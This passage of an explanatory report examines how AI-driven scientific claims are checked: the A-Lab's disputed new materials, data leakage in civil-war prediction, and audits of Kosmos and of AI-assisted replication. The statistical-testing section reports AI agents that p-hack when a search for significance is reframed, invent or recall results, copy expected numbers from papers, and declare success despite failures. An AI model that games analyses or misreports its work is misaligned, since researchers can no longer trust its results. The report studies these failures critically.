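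The A-Lab's pattern has no such peak, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. The group, whose senior members were Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, also used the size of the cube to estimate how much nickel the powder contained. Pure magnesium oxide has an edge of 4.214 Å and pure nickel oxide one of 4.172 Å, and mixtures fall in between roughly in proportion. An edge of 4.203 Å therefore means that (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172), or about a quarter, of the metal is nickel. The powder had the right composition, but its atoms were not arranged as claimed. Chemists already knew this mixed oxide, and Szymanski and colleagues cite a 1992 report of it in their own supplement, where they list earlier work on their targets.

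X-ray diffraction cannot always show whether a compound's atoms are ordered. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin has 50 electrons while antimony has 51, so the out-of-step reflections from layers containing them nearly cancel even when the atoms are ordered. One of the A-Lab's targets was a lead oxide with tin and antimony, and its calculated X-ray pattern is almost the same with or without the order. Neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish elements that X-rays cannot, because neutrons scatter off nuclei.

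In another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordered magnesium and copper atoms would add a peak at 9.3° that the known disordered version lacks, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. The scans would have looked much the same for either version, so passing this check should not have raised anyone's confidence that the atoms were ordered.

### Why poor fits passed

Chemists commonly use Rietveld refinement to identify the compounds in a powder. They start from a list of candidate structures, calculate the whole diffraction pattern the mixture would give, and adjust quantities such as cell size and the share of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A number called *R*wp measures the remaining mismatch.

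At the A-Lab, a neural network proposed the list of compounds and another program did the refinement. According to the supplement, the developers trained the second program on eight patterns, all from one compound, Li₂MnO₃. They rewarded it for reducing *R*wp and penalised it for crashing the software or taking too many steps without improvement. In a test on three mixtures of two known compounds, it estimated the proportions fairly accurately. The A-Lab's products were harder to analyse because many contained several by-products and nobody knew beforehand what was in them.

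A low mismatch is also weaker evidence than it seems because, according to Leeman and colleagues, an unexplained peak may raise the number no more than slightly wrong peak shapes do. Wrong shapes usually matter little, but an unexplained peak means that a compound is missing from the list or that the whole model is wrong. Refinement also measures how well only one list of compounds fits, so someone has to try other lists. For the target Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients.

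People at the A-Lab also contributed to the errors. When the automatic fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they refitted the data by hand with a disordered version of the target, and counted the synthesis as a success if that version kept the crystal structure and composition. Changing the prediction after seeing the data made it much harder to refute. For example, the predicted ordered form of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ should produce a very strong peak at 17.9°, but the measured pattern matched a disordered version that other chemists had reported in 2003.

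Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems in the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab's team classed as full successes. Many had more than one problem.

| Problem | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The fitted structure is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

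The critics objected to the analysis of all but one of the 36 materials. The original total of 41 also included seven "partial successes", in which the target made up less than half of the powder, but left out two of the 36 that needed human help. Solid-state chemists normally aim for a nearly pure sample, partly because they also have to measure which elements a new compound contains, and measuring a mixture gives only its average composition.

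### Why the critics found no new material

Leeman and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims a new material. If known compounds can explain the diffraction pattern, there is no reason to infer an unknown one. Looking only for signs of the target can easily lead to a false match, because hundreds of thousands of materials are known and many have similar patterns. Leeman and colleagues were willing to accept that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%), but all three had appeared in the literature between 2021 and 2023.

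The criticism also has limits. Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw measurements, so they reconstructed the patterns from published images and estimated the instrument's settings. They worked out alternative fits for some compounds but only suggested likely matches for others. They do not claim that their fits are definitive or that the ordered compounds are impossible to make. Their evidence shows that most of the patterns can be explained without a new material, which is enough to defeat the original claim but doesn't establish what every powder contained.

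Whether a compound counts as new also depends partly on timing. Mineralogists described CaFe₂P₂O₉, one of the three accepted compounds, as a natural mineral in 2023, after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted their article. By the strict standard, the robots did not discover it, although the prediction that it should exist was right.

### The reply and the correction

In December 2023 Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, responded on LinkedIn with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him conceding that a human could do "a higher-quality refinement", but he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Palgrave described the automated analysis as "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading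 journal. She explained that swapping one element for another in a molecule usually changes its crystal completely, whereas an inorganic solid can keep the same structure. The software mistook a change of composition for a new compound.

In 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski and colleagues. They now say that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and they have removed "novel" from the title. They also refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the new analysis. The refitting supported 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive, because known compounds could also explain those patterns. They removed one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. The count is now 36 successes out of 57.

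This concedes most of what the critics argued about novelty. The two sides still disagree about identity, partly over whether a partly disordered version of a target counts as the target. Szymanski and colleagues say it does, and report that only fits that include it are satisfactory. Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material, since order affects properties such as magnetism and conductivity. A battery developer looking for any material with a given composition might side with the A-Lab, but the powder would not suit someone who wants the magnetic behaviour calculated for the ordered crystal.

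### Confirming products in 2026

Reviewers of automated laboratories have become more careful about the steps between an idea and a confirmed product. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), for instance, treats predicting a material, synthesizing it with robots and confirming the product's identity as separate claims. At the University of Florida, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tested 34 predicted compounds by trying to make them, melting the elements together in an electric arc (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). People did the melting rather than an autonomous laboratory, but the targets came from the Materials Project and two similar databases.

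The researchers first identified the products by hand, then repeated the work with software. The software's library included a disordered version of every ordered structure, so they could see which fit the data better. They also let the degree of order vary between 0 (random) and 1 (exactly as predicted). One compound, YAl₃Cu₂, came out at 0.7, so neither a purely ordered nor a purely random model would have described it. Anthropic's Claude models wrote analysis code and ran refinements on instruction, while the researchers compared the output with the measurements and made every final choice of structure.

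Only eight of the 34 compounds formed a predicted structure or a close relative of it, and three of the eight were already known. Ten formed disordered versions, although the fits could not rule out order in three of those ten. Two of the three contain iron and cobalt, neighbours in the periodic table, and Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that any extra peaks from order would have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. They regard three compounds as entirely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample after a week at 1,000°C.

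Even this careful group nearly repeated one of the A-Lab's mistakes. They had relied mainly on databases to screen out known compounds, and only a later, more thorough search found papers that had already reported three of their products. One of the three was in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had labelled it theoretical. Measuring the sample cannot reveal this kind of error, because the chemist has identified the compound correctly and is wrong only in thinking it is new.

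*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), a study at Johns Hopkins University, compared synthesis plans from people and from language models. People made the samples, took the powder patterns and also collected data from single crystals. Leeman and colleagues had suggested replacing powder analysis with single-crystal diffraction, which measures reflections in different directions separately instead of merging them into one curve. Single-crystal diffraction is more reliable for working out a new structure, but someone has to grow a crystal first, which can be difficult to automate.

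### Getting an experiment to work

Robots took over most of the manual work at the A-Lab, though people still refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with faults, which interrupted about 3.9% of operations over a year and a half. The A-Lab also could not regrind and reheat a product, as chemists commonly do when a reaction is too slow. Its team tried this or a higher temperature by hand on eleven failed targets and reported two more successes. A failed synthesis may therefore mean only that the person or robot did not apply the usual remedy, and treating it as proof that the compound cannot exist risks a false rejection.

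Leading language models already outperform experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models could also supply that know-how to beginners at the bench. They assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is four people and five if the groups were about equal in size.

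The difference is not statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. A rough 95% range for the effect of AI help runs from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about six, which would nearly double the completion rate. The trial does show that these models did not turn most beginners into competent experimenters. There is reason to trust the result because independent assessors judged the outcomes and the researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Earlier studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered short tasks. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

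The trial measured whether people could do an experiment and did not ask them to judge anyone else's. It suggests that good written advice is not enough for someone who wants to check an AI system's claim in the laboratory. They will need a trained person or a well-equipped robot to run the test. Otherwise, they won't know whether a negative result is due to a false claim or poor technique.

### A hypothesis that an outside laboratory confirmed

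In Gary Peltz's test of drugs for liver scarring, described at the start, one organisation supplied the hypothesis and another ran the experiment, whereas at the A-Lab one system proposed the recipes, ran them and interpreted the results. Two of the three drugs proposed by Google DeepMind's agent worked, and neither of Peltz's own two did. Peltz was competing with the agent, so he had little reason to favour its candidates. Drugs could also clearly fail the test, since three of the five did not work.

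Peltz's measurement was also closer to the claim. He measured whether liver cells scar less, which is almost exactly what the hypothesis was about, so he did not have to infer it from a pattern that other explanations might fit as well. He still had to know how to keep human liver cells alive, recognise scarring, and tell a drug that prevents it from one that merely harms the cells.

The result supports the claim that the two drugs reduce scarring in this kind of cell. It does not show that the agent's reasons for choosing them were right, because a drug can work through a different mechanism from the one that made it look promising. It also does not show that the agent chooses better than an expert. If two of five candidates work and the agent chose three of the five, there is a 30% chance that both successes are among the agent's three by luck alone. The statistical problem would be worse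 if a laboratory tested hundreds of AI suggestions and published only the hits. An experiment also cannot establish that a hypothesis is new. As with the materials, someone has to search the literature.

### Reading the instrument

Automation was better at running the A-Lab's check than at choosing it or interpreting the result. The choice went wrong when nobody extended a scan by a degree or two to catch a decisive peak, and the interpretation went wrong when a good enough fit replaced a comparison with known compounds. Choosing and interpreting both require knowledge of the materials. A chemist who knows that magnesium and nickel readily swap places will calculate where the ordering peak should be and look there first. Someone without that knowledge can learn to run the refinement software in a reasonable time, but will probably accept a fit that looks good.

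Leeman, Palgrave and Schoop found the errors without making any of the compounds. They used published images, ordinary refinement software and the catalogue of known crystals, and a trained student could follow most of their individual checks once told which peak or compound to look for. But several of the researchers make such materials for a living, and their suspicions drew on knowing what heating the ingredients usually produces. For the layered target KMn₃O₆, for example, they knew that heating a common potassium–manganese compound above 800°C gives a simpler layered oxide, and that the A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000°C. The case shows that experts can check a synthesis they did not perform, but not how well someone with no furnace experience would have done.

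## Statistical testing: civil-war prediction and AI analysts who search for significance

Researchers who train a program to predict civil wars have to test it on wars that have already happened, because they cannot order a new experiment the way Peltz did for his drug candidates. Statistical tests make this possible, but they can mislead badly when researchers use the same records to produce a claim and to test it.

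### Programs that seemed to foresee civil wars

Political scientists have long estimated the risk of civil war with logistic regression, which gives each variable, such as national income or type of government, one weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. In four papers between 2016 and 2019, researchers reported that machine learning did much better, using methods such as random forests, which combine many small decision rules and so can pick up more complicated patterns.

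Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), computer scientists at Princeton University and not specialists in civil war, re-examined research on predicting civil war in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Their search found 124 papers, and they kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, tested on separate data, and shared their complete code and data. They read the text and code of each, and where they found an error, they corrected it and reran the analysis. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only ones that reported an advantage for complex machine learning. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

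The usual score for such programs is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a program assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which war broke out than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. After the corrections, complex methods did no better than logistic regression in three of the four studies. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

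The cause was data leakage, meaning that information from the test data reached the model while researchers were building it. Three of the four studies mishandled missing values. Records of poor or unstable countries have many gaps, and researchers often use software to estimate the missing figures. If the software uses the training and test records together, the estimates can carry information from one set to the other.

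In an extreme, invented case, software fills each gap in economic growth with the average for years with the same outcome, −3.17% for war years and 2.46% for peaceful ones. The figure −3.17 then appears repeatedly, but only in war years, including those in the test records. A program that learns "exactly −3.17 means war" will get an excellent score but would be useless for predicting next year, because nobody could fill next year's gap without knowing whether a war was coming. A random forest can pick out that one value with two rules, whereas logistic regression has only a single weight for growth. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that leakage inflated the scores of both kinds of model, but those of the complex ones more.

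The fourth study used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome itself. In one of the medical studies that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, researchers similarly predicted high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs.

### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected 22 reviews of errors in other fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and every review reported leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), the preprint, had counted 329. They regard the count as a lower limit because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. They sort leakage into eight kinds. Some of the examples in the table below are theirs, and the last column shows what a checker would have to look at.

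| Kind of leakage | Example | Where a checker would find it |
|---|---|---|
| No test data | Scoring a program on the records it learned from | The code |
| Joint preparation | Filling gaps in training and test records together | The code |
| Choosing variables on all the data | Keeping the ten variables that best match the outcome, test records included | The code |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets | The data |
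| Illegitimate variable | Blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure | Knowledge of the subject |
| Wrong order in time | Training on 2010 and testing on 2005 | The dates in the data |
| Related records | Observations of one patient in both sets | Knowledge of which records belong together |
| Biased test sample | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism | Knowledge of who entered the sample |

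Reading the civil-war papers alone could not have revealed any of their errors, according to the preprint. This makes peer review a poor check for leakage, since reviewers often receive no code and rarely have time to run it. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that researchers answer 21 questions about how they kept the test data separate. They report that these questions would have exposed all four civil-war errors, although they already knew the errors when they tried the questions. Readers cannot verify a researcher's answers without the code.

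A test without leakage can still give weak evidence. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared programs. In one of the studies without leakage, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its program scored 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the program's lead over the older models could easily have been luck.

### The arithmetic of many tests

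A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no effect and asks how often chance would then produce a result at least as strong as the observed one. The answer is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that they let through 5% of tests where there is nothing to find. If somebody runs 100 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one passes is

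1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

and on average five will.

AI agents make it easy to run many statistical tests. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes, Claude Code had compared all pairs of variables and reported the strongest link: people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Ten variables, for example, would make 45 pairs. If none of them were related and the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.019 or lower would still be 1 − 0.981⁴⁵, or about 58%.

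The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 45 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0011, and the education result is not significant. Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many tests there were. Claude Code stated that it had searched all the pairs, but a researcher who copied only the p-value into a paper would hide the problem.

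Significant results can mislead even when nobody searches for them. Suppose 5% of the hypotheses in a field are true and tests have a power of 80%, meaning they detect four out of five real effects. With *p* = 0.05, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the formula from the start of the report gives 0.04/0.0875, so a significant result is right only 46% of the time.

Suppose an analyst tries five analyses for each hypothesis and reports any that gives a significant result. If the five were independent, the share of false hypotheses that pass would rise from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Even if every true hypothesis then passed, only 19% of the significant results would be right. Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the effect is usually smaller. Statisticians call this practice p-hacking. An analyst can do it without bad intent, since they may honestly prefer whichever method gives the result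 they expected.

### Do AI agents p-hack?

Whether AI analysts search for significance depends on how people ask them. Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, four datasets from published political science in which there was little or no effect to find. According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the researchers described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents tried one statistical model after another to find larger effects. Estimates were inflated more in studies whose design left more choices open.

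In a larger experiment, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026) gave AI agents three datasets. One came from the best-known study showing that experts disagree about the same data, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The other datasets came from a trial of AI help for programmers and a long-running survey of American voters. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate and left the other decisions to the agents. They tested four language models under five instructions, which ranged from a remark that the hypothesis was implausible to open encouragement to p-hack.

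The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most encouraging instruction than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the voter survey and 66 in the programming trial. An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them. It rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions openly encouraged p-hacking, but only 21 to 23% of those whose instructions did not ask for a search for significance. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the difference between the instructions but did not eliminate it.

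Simply telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made little difference in that experiment. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found otherwise. They asked Claude Code four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent received a paragraph describing a prior belief and was told to analyse the data rigorously, but not to reach a particular result. Each fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

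Agents with opposite beliefs began with nearly identical results, but their results diverged over the rounds, and choosing a final model widened the gap. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views who had studied the same survey. One likely reason for the contrast with Bertran and colleagues is that these agents had to try 100 models, so a mild preference had many chances to affect the results. Specifying the target quantity in advance does not seem to explain the contrast, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they did so.

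Two agents in the experiment obtained almost the same small negative estimate. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and added a correction for them. Both responses are reasonable. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill from its integrity. P-hacking is a failure of integrity that a skilled analyst can commit without making a technical mistake.

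### Why reviewers passed opposite conclusions

Miao and colleagues asked reviewers whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports. On each question, it passed reports on the two sides at rates that did not differ significantly. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31. The human reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

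The reviewers saw a summary like a paper's methods section, which describes one analysis and leaves out the other 99. Bertran and colleagues' auditor read everything the agent had done, and it rejected far more runs from agents that had searched for support. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a checker needs the log of an analysis as well as the finished report.

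Logs also make a new kind of check possible. Miao and colleagues kept all 4,392 models that their agents had fitted to the immigration data and that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. They defined the m-value of a reported result as twice the share of analyses in this collection that are at least as extreme in the same direction, so if three analyses in 100 are at least as negative as the reported one, *m* is 0.06. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value concerns the same analysis applied to different data.

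If human researchers had picked their analyses at random from the collection, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among statistically significant results. One team reported an effect more than 12 standard errors below zero, which sampling error almost certainly can't explain, yet its m-value was only 0.03. The collection cost about $100 to produce, and rebuilding it with Codex gave nearly the same ranking of the human results.

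A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, perhaps because of selective reporting or because the team understood the data better than most. A typical result may be wrong if most agents make the same poor choice. An m-value therefore cannot replace a judgement about which analysis is best.

### When the wording changes the reading

Agents can also misread results that are already fixed. Balani and Panda asked a language model to interpret four statistical summaries under four different instructions and collected 480 responses. Under a neutral instruction, the model got the substance wrong in only one of 120 responses. When told to be brutally critical, it cast unjustified doubt on a real, strong effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to look hard for anything meaningful in a study too small to settle the question, it misjudged the study all 30 times, usually by calling it good evidence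 of no effect. This error was unexpected because the instruction pushed for a positive finding.

The model never misread the summary that contained a confounder, a hidden factor that explains an apparent effect, perhaps because the figures plainly showed that the effect vanished after a correction. Another language model scored the responses, so some scores may be wrong. Even so, when an AI system harshly criticizes an analysis because someone asked it to, the criticism is weak evidence that the analysis is bad.

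### Preregistration and held-out data

Researchers have two main defences against searching for significance. Preregistration means publicly depositing the hypothesis, measure, sample and test before looking at the data. This commits the researcher to one analysis, so a 5% threshold again lets through about 5% of false hypotheses. It offers less protection for old datasets, because the researcher may have explored them already and a language model may know the published answer. In early runs of Bertran and colleagues' experiment, some agents recalled the published findings about red cards instead of analysing the data, and others invented their results.

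Held-out data let the researcher explore the remaining records freely, but they lose their value with repeated use. Suppose that 20 programs with no predictive skill each make 100 predictions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. The best of the 20 will typically get about 59 right. An agent that repeatedly checks its score on the held-out records and selects the best version will therefore report skill that its program doesn't have. In prediction contests, an independent organiser withholds the test data until the end, but in most research the same person or agent has the whole file from the start.

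Neither defence helps if the analysis addresses the wrong question. The estimated effect of immigration, for example, depends heavily on how immigration is measured. In Miao and colleagues' collection, using the number of immigrants already living in a country cut the odds of a positive conclusion to about a ninth, while using the number arriving multiplied them by about five. A preregistered plan would specify one of these measures, but the right one depends on what the researcher means by immigration.

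Held-out data and preregistration do not guard against confounders either. Suppose heart disease affects 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, coffee has no effect on it, and 60% of coffee drinkers smoke but 20% of other people do. Then 16% of coffee drinkers have heart disease and 12% of the others. Held-out records from the same population will show the same four-point gap, and so will a preregistered test that leaves out smoking. Both methods can also miss the effects of an unrepresentative sample. Kapoor and Narayanan cite programs for detecting pneumonia that worked on X-ray images from one hospital and failed on another's, because the hospitals made their images slightly differently. Held-out images from the first hospital would not have revealed this.

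### Checking data that a model has labelled

Language models increasingly produce the data as well, for instance by sorting thousands of news reports into violent and peaceful events. Balani and Panda describe a study by Baumann and colleagues, who repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. The choice of model and the wording of the instructions could reverse the statistical conclusion. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing in advance to run a study on the next model released. A researcher cannot adjust the instructions to suit a model that does not exist yet, so the new model works rather like held-out data, though it may share mistakes with the old one.

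The obvious check is to read some of the labels. If a share *q* of the labels is wrong and a person checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately

*q* = 3/*n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty checks without an error are thus compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. Among 10,000 news reports, that would be 1,000 wrong labels. To bring the limit down to 1% takes 300 clean checks.

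The rule assumes that the reader notices every error. If they notice only half, 30 clean checks are consistent with an error rate as high as 20%. The sample must also be random, since a person who reads the first 30 reports may see only one country or one year. An error rate is also an average, so if the model mislabels 2% of reports overall but nearly all of those written in one language, the errors could create a false difference between countries.

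### What a statistician can check without the subject

A statistician who knows nothing about civil war can count the tests, search for duplicate records and rerun the code with the training and test data properly separated. They can also shuffle the data to remove any real connection and repeat the whole analysis, which should find nothing if the procedure is sound. When Miao and colleagues did this with the immigration figures, their two groups of agents still disagreed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data, so part of the original disagreement came from the search alone.

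Other checks depend on knowing how the data arose. Someone has to know that a variable in a war dataset was compiled after the fighting started, that the same patient appears under two numbers, or that smokers drink more coffee. AI agents do not reliably have this knowledge. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, let agents attempt four machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper, and three failed. The recurring faults included too little knowledge of the field and declaring success despite obvious failures. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

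Miao and colleagues chose their human reviewers for statistical training. The reviewers passed most of the reports, but we do not know whether specialists in immigration or nutrition would have accepted them. Kapoor and Narayanan's results also suggest that statistical training is not always enough. Three of the four errors they found in the civil-war papers were in the handling of missing values, which an outsider can follow through the code. To recognise the fourth, they had to work out what the variables meant. They could find these errors only because the researchers had shared their code and data.

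## Auditing AI-written analysis code: replication teams and the Kosmos reports

A checker who has the code and data can rerun the code to see whether it gives the published numbers, or read it to see whether it does what the researchers claim. Rerunning is easier, and AI agents have become good at it since 2024. The evidence that AI helps people find mistakes in code is much weaker.

### Checking published studies with and without ChatGPT

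*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) tested both skills in a randomised experiment. At seven events in 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues divided 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams. Each team received a study from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology, together with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, list any coding errors, and carry out two extra analyses to test how well the results held up.

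Teams were randomly assigned to one of three groups. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves. The organisers relied on the teams' honesty to enforce this.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
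| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduction | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good extra analyses | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, where a major error is one that could in principle change the result, such as a wrongly defined outcome variable. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after adjusting for skill and other factors), but the differences in minor errors could easily be. It is less clear why teams using ChatGPT found fewer major errors. Participants became co-authors of the article whatever they found, so some may have searched less hard because they thought ChatGPT would do the searching for them.

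On average, teams missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about, such as wrongly joined datasets, uncleaned variables, and regressions that differed from the article's description. The adjusted differences between the groups imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. If three human-only teams had checked the same study and missed errors independently of one another, they would together still have missed nearly half.

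Before each event, the organisers had reproduced the chosen results, changing little more than file paths, even though some of the studies contained known errors. Rerunning a program that contains a mistake gives the same wrong number. A successful reproduction shows that the published number came from this code and data, which rules out some typing errors and lost files, but it does not test whether the analysis is correct.

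### Reproduction by agents in 2026

The teams in that experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, mostly through a chat window. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents that can run programs and fix them without help. They gave the agents the data and code from 54 social-science papers and set 221 tasks, nearly all of them to reproduce a particular result.

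Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task right for 35.8% of the papers. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code contained a file path from its author's computer. Claude Code's score is unlikely to come from memorized results, because it did about as well on papers published after its training data ended.

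These figures are not directly comparable with the 37% for AI-led teams, because Alizadeh and colleagues used different papers and kept only results that came out identically in three manual runs. But the improvement is too large to dismiss, and newer models may do better. Using AI for these checks could also save money. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study checked at ten leading economics journals.

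Ten of the tasks could not be done because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they had only the data and code. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63.3% (11 failures in 30 attempts over three runs) and Codex's fell to 90.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents with the paper tended to take the expected number from it. Access to the paper slightly improved overall accuracy, so the total score alone would not have shown this problem.

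A high score on this benchmark does not show that an agent can find errors, because the other 211 results were all reproducible, whether or not the original analysis was sound. A checker who wants an agent to both reproduce a result and audit the code has to ask for each separately.

### Grading Kosmos statement by statement

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, writes its own analyses instead of rerunning other people's. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective. In a run of up to 12 hours, many agents analyse the data and search the literature, and Kosmos then writes reports in which each statement links to code or a published paper. An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and processes 1,500 papers.

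In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists graded 102 statements from three reports. The paper gives only percentages, but the counts in the table match them exactly.

| Type of statement | Graded accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Because there are so few statements, the rough 95% ranges are wide, at 74% to 92% for data analysis and 36% to 77% for interpretation. The gap between the two is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

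Mitchener and colleagues, many of whom work at Edison Scientific, describe the graders as independent expert scientists. The company wrote the graders' instructions. To check a statement about the data, graders analysed the same dataset in Python without seeing Kosmos's code. For a statement about the literature, they searched for papers that supported or contradicted it. For an interpretation, they assumed the reported results were right and judged whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference. Graders could answer "unsure", but if a statement was unclear, the company clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Graders may therefore have rated some vague statements more favourably than an ordinary reader would.

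Statements backed by code probably did better because they were narrower and a computer had produced the numbers in them. For example, Kosmos reported that the correlation between two substances in mouse brains fell from 0.910 to 0.744 (p = 0.149) after it accounted for a third substance, and a grader got exactly the same figures. A reader can partly check this result without rerunning the code, because a correlation of 0.744 with one control variable gives a p-value of about 0.15 if it is across the six mice in the cooled group.

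Code can run without errors even when the conclusion drawn from it is too strong. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Its interpretations were also less accurate, even though graders had to accept the underlying results as true. In a finished report, an interpretation could be wrong because of a bad inference or an incorrect underlying result.

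The 85.5% figure means another analyst could get the same finding from the same data. It does not show that Kosmos chose the best analysis or that the data were suitable for the question. A flawed column in the dataset would mislead both Kosmos and the grader.

Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At the overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of them would be wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.3%. Readers therefore have to check any claim they want to rely on.

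### How 1,000 patients become 1,800 rows

One of Kosmos's incorrect statements was that, in mice kept warm, the share of a certain type of fat in the brain was strongly correlated with the amount of carnosine, a small molecule. The grader found that Kosmos had mixed up values for some of the mice. With the right values, the correlation was weak and not significant (p ≈ 0.3). This is a silent error, in which the code runs to the end and gives a plausible but wrong number.

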